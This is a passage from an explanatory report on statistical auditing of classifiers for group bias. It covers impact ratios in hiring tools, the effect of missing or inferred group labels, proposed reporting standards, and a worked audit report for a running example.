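The evidence for this is strong, but analyzing each position separately again leaves some groups small. If a position has 30 applicants from one group and 300 from the most-selected group, and the tool recommends 58% of the larger group, the difference is significant only if the smaller group's impact ratio is below about 0.68. Many positions with a true ratio of 0.75 would therefore pass. On the other hand, comparing each group with whichever group did best in that position exaggerates chance gaps, and correcting for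 the number of positions doesn't remove this effect. The percentages in the table are reasonable estimates, not exact counts of discriminatory models. An audit could report the pooled ratio, the ratio for each large position, and the number of positions too small to test.

The study also can't show whether the recommendations were correct, because the researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well. They acknowledge this and add that under US law, evidence of adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation without such a measure.

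Other critics think that even a correctly calculated impact ratio can be the wrong measure. Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, in *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, argue from experience at the audit firm Eticas. They imagine an employer that hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 1 of 2 female ones. The impact ratio is 1, although something has evidently kept women from applying. They would also compare the applicants with the population from which the employer recruits. (Under New York's rules the auditor could leave the women out altogether, because two people out of 102 are just under 2% of the data.)

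### People whose group is unknown

An auditor can sort people into groups only if someone has recorded which group they belong to. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues excluded these applicants and expect their estimate of adverse impact to be too low as a result, partly because many positions had fewer than 30 applicants with a known race.

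Missing labels can also distort the size of a gap. Suppose the auditor in the running example tested 1,180 people, but 80 didn't state their group, and the classifier was right for 70 of those 80. The 80 could change the result in either direction:

- If the 70 correct cases belong to group B and the 10 errors to group A, the accuracies are 89.1% for A and 90.0% for B, a gap of −0.9 points.
- If the 10 errors belong to group B and the 70 correct cases to group A, the accuracies are 90.7% and 75.5%, a gap of 15.2 points.

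These are extreme assumptions, but nothing in the data excludes them. The range is about as wide as the confidence interval for the gap, even though only 7% of the labels are missing. Testing more people wouldn't narrow the range if the same share left the question blank. New York requires audits to report how many people have an unknown group, which is enough to warn readers. If audits also published how many of those people the classifier got right, readers could calculate this range.

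Some auditors guess the missing groups from names or addresses, as Huang and Hooker did with zip codes in their insurance audit. New York forbids it for bias audits. Guessing tends to shrink a real gap because it mixes the groups. If 20 of every 100 people whom a program assigns to group B really belong to group A, group B's measured accuracy would be

0.80 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 84.4%

and the gap would fall from 7 points to 5.6. But the ban has a cost, since an employer that never asks applicants for their race may have nothing to audit. It can then use other employers' data or test data. The EU AI Act takes a different approach and lets developers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions.

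Tomar studied the narrower question of whether missing group labels change which method an auditor recommends for reducing bias. He compared five methods on four prediction tasks from US census data, hiding some or all of the group labels from the methods. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons. It changed even more often, in 53.8% of comparisons, when he kept all the labels and changed only the random seed.

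The result is weak evidence about how missing labels affect a measured gap, because Tomar kept the full labels for the evaluation. As he acknowledges, the rerun also drew different rows of data, which probably made it less stable than changing only the seed would have. A figure such as 37.3% can't be interpreted without knowing how much variation would occur anyway.

Tomar proposes that every such audit publish nine things:

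| Question | What the audit should state |
|---|---|
| What did it compare? | Every method considered; the rule for choosing one; which methods gave identical predictions |
| How much is the comparison worth? | How often a rerun changes the result; how many group labels were available; whether some groups lost more labels than others |
| Who bears the cost? | Gaps for combinations of groups; the lowest group accuracy; which group has it, and how often that changes |

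He found that the last item matters because the worst-off group often changes by chance. In 58.4% of comparable cases, two runs with complete labels but different seeds disagreed about which combination of race and sex had the lowest accuracy.

New York requires auditors to disclose which small groups they left out and to cover combinations of groups, but not to report any accuracy. Tomar therefore overstates its requirements when he writes that three of the nine items, including the lowest group accuracy, largely restate them. His standard lacks some things that an accuracy audit needs, such as a confidence interval for each gap and the smallest gap the audit could have detected.

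### A filled-in report for the running example

The report below uses version 2 of the running example and the 80 people whose group is unknown. It assumes that the auditor chose the chi-square test and a margin of 10 points before seeing the data. The last column lists the texts that call for each item, excluding the unfinished European standard.

| Item | Report | Who calls for it |
|---|---|---|
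| Definition of groups | A and B, as people described themselves on the application form. No inferred labels | Model cards; New York fixes the categories and bars inferred labels |
| Counts and errors | A: 1,000 people, 100 errors. B: 100 people, 17 errors | New York, for the counts of people; STARD-AI, for a table of results against true outcomes |
| Accuracy, with 95% intervals | A: 90.0% (88.0 to 91.7). B: 83.0% (74.5 to 89.1) | TRIPOD+AI and the FDA draft; model cards where possible; the EU AI Act, without the intervals |
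| Δ (A minus B), with 95% interval | 7.0 points (0.6 to 15.7), by Newcombe's method | None for accuracy; ISO/IEC 19795-10 covers differences in matching errors |
| Test and unit of analysis | Chi-square test, p = 0.030. One case per person, one trained model | The 1978 US guidelines considered significance; STARD-AI covers statistical methods; TRIPOD+AI covers clusters such as hospitals |
| Number of comparisons | One, planned in advance | None asks for the number; STARD-AI separates planned from exploratory analyses |
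| Minimum detectable gap | About 12 points at 80% power | None; TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI ask how the authors chose the sample size |
| Base rates | 20% in both groups | TRIPOD+AI, through the number of outcome events |
| True positive rates | A: 70% (63 to 76). B: 50% (30 to 70) | TRIPOD+AI, the FDA draft or model cards, if the author uses this metric |
| True negative rates | A: 95% (93 to 96). B: 91% (83 to 96) | The same |
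| Missing group labels | 80 of 1,180 people; the classifier was right for 70 of them. Depending on their groups, Δ could be −0.9 to 15.2 points | New York, for the number of people; TRIPOD+AI, for missing data; Tomar's proposal |
| Conclusion | Inconclusive | None |

The p-value of 0.030 is some evidence that the classifier is less accurate for group B, but the auditor also has to decide whether the gap is tolerable. The result is inconclusive on that question because the 90% Newcombe interval, which is the right one for an equivalence test, includes gaps on both sides of the 10-point margin. It runs from 1.5 to 14.2 points.

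A company might prefer to write that the audit "found no gap above the tolerable margin", which is true of the estimate and misleading about the evidence. *Label leakage unmasked* avoids the similar mistake of treating a non-significant result as proof of fairness. A conclusion for the running example could read:

> The audit is inconclusive about whether the accuracy gap is within the agreed margin of 10 points. In this test the classifier was 7 points less accurate for group B than for group A, but the true gap could be negligible or as large as about 16 points, and 80 people of unknown group add further uncertainty. The classifier found only 10 of the 20 positive cases in group B, which is a reason to test that group first. If the true gap is 7 points, showing that it is within the margin would take about 1,590 people from each group.
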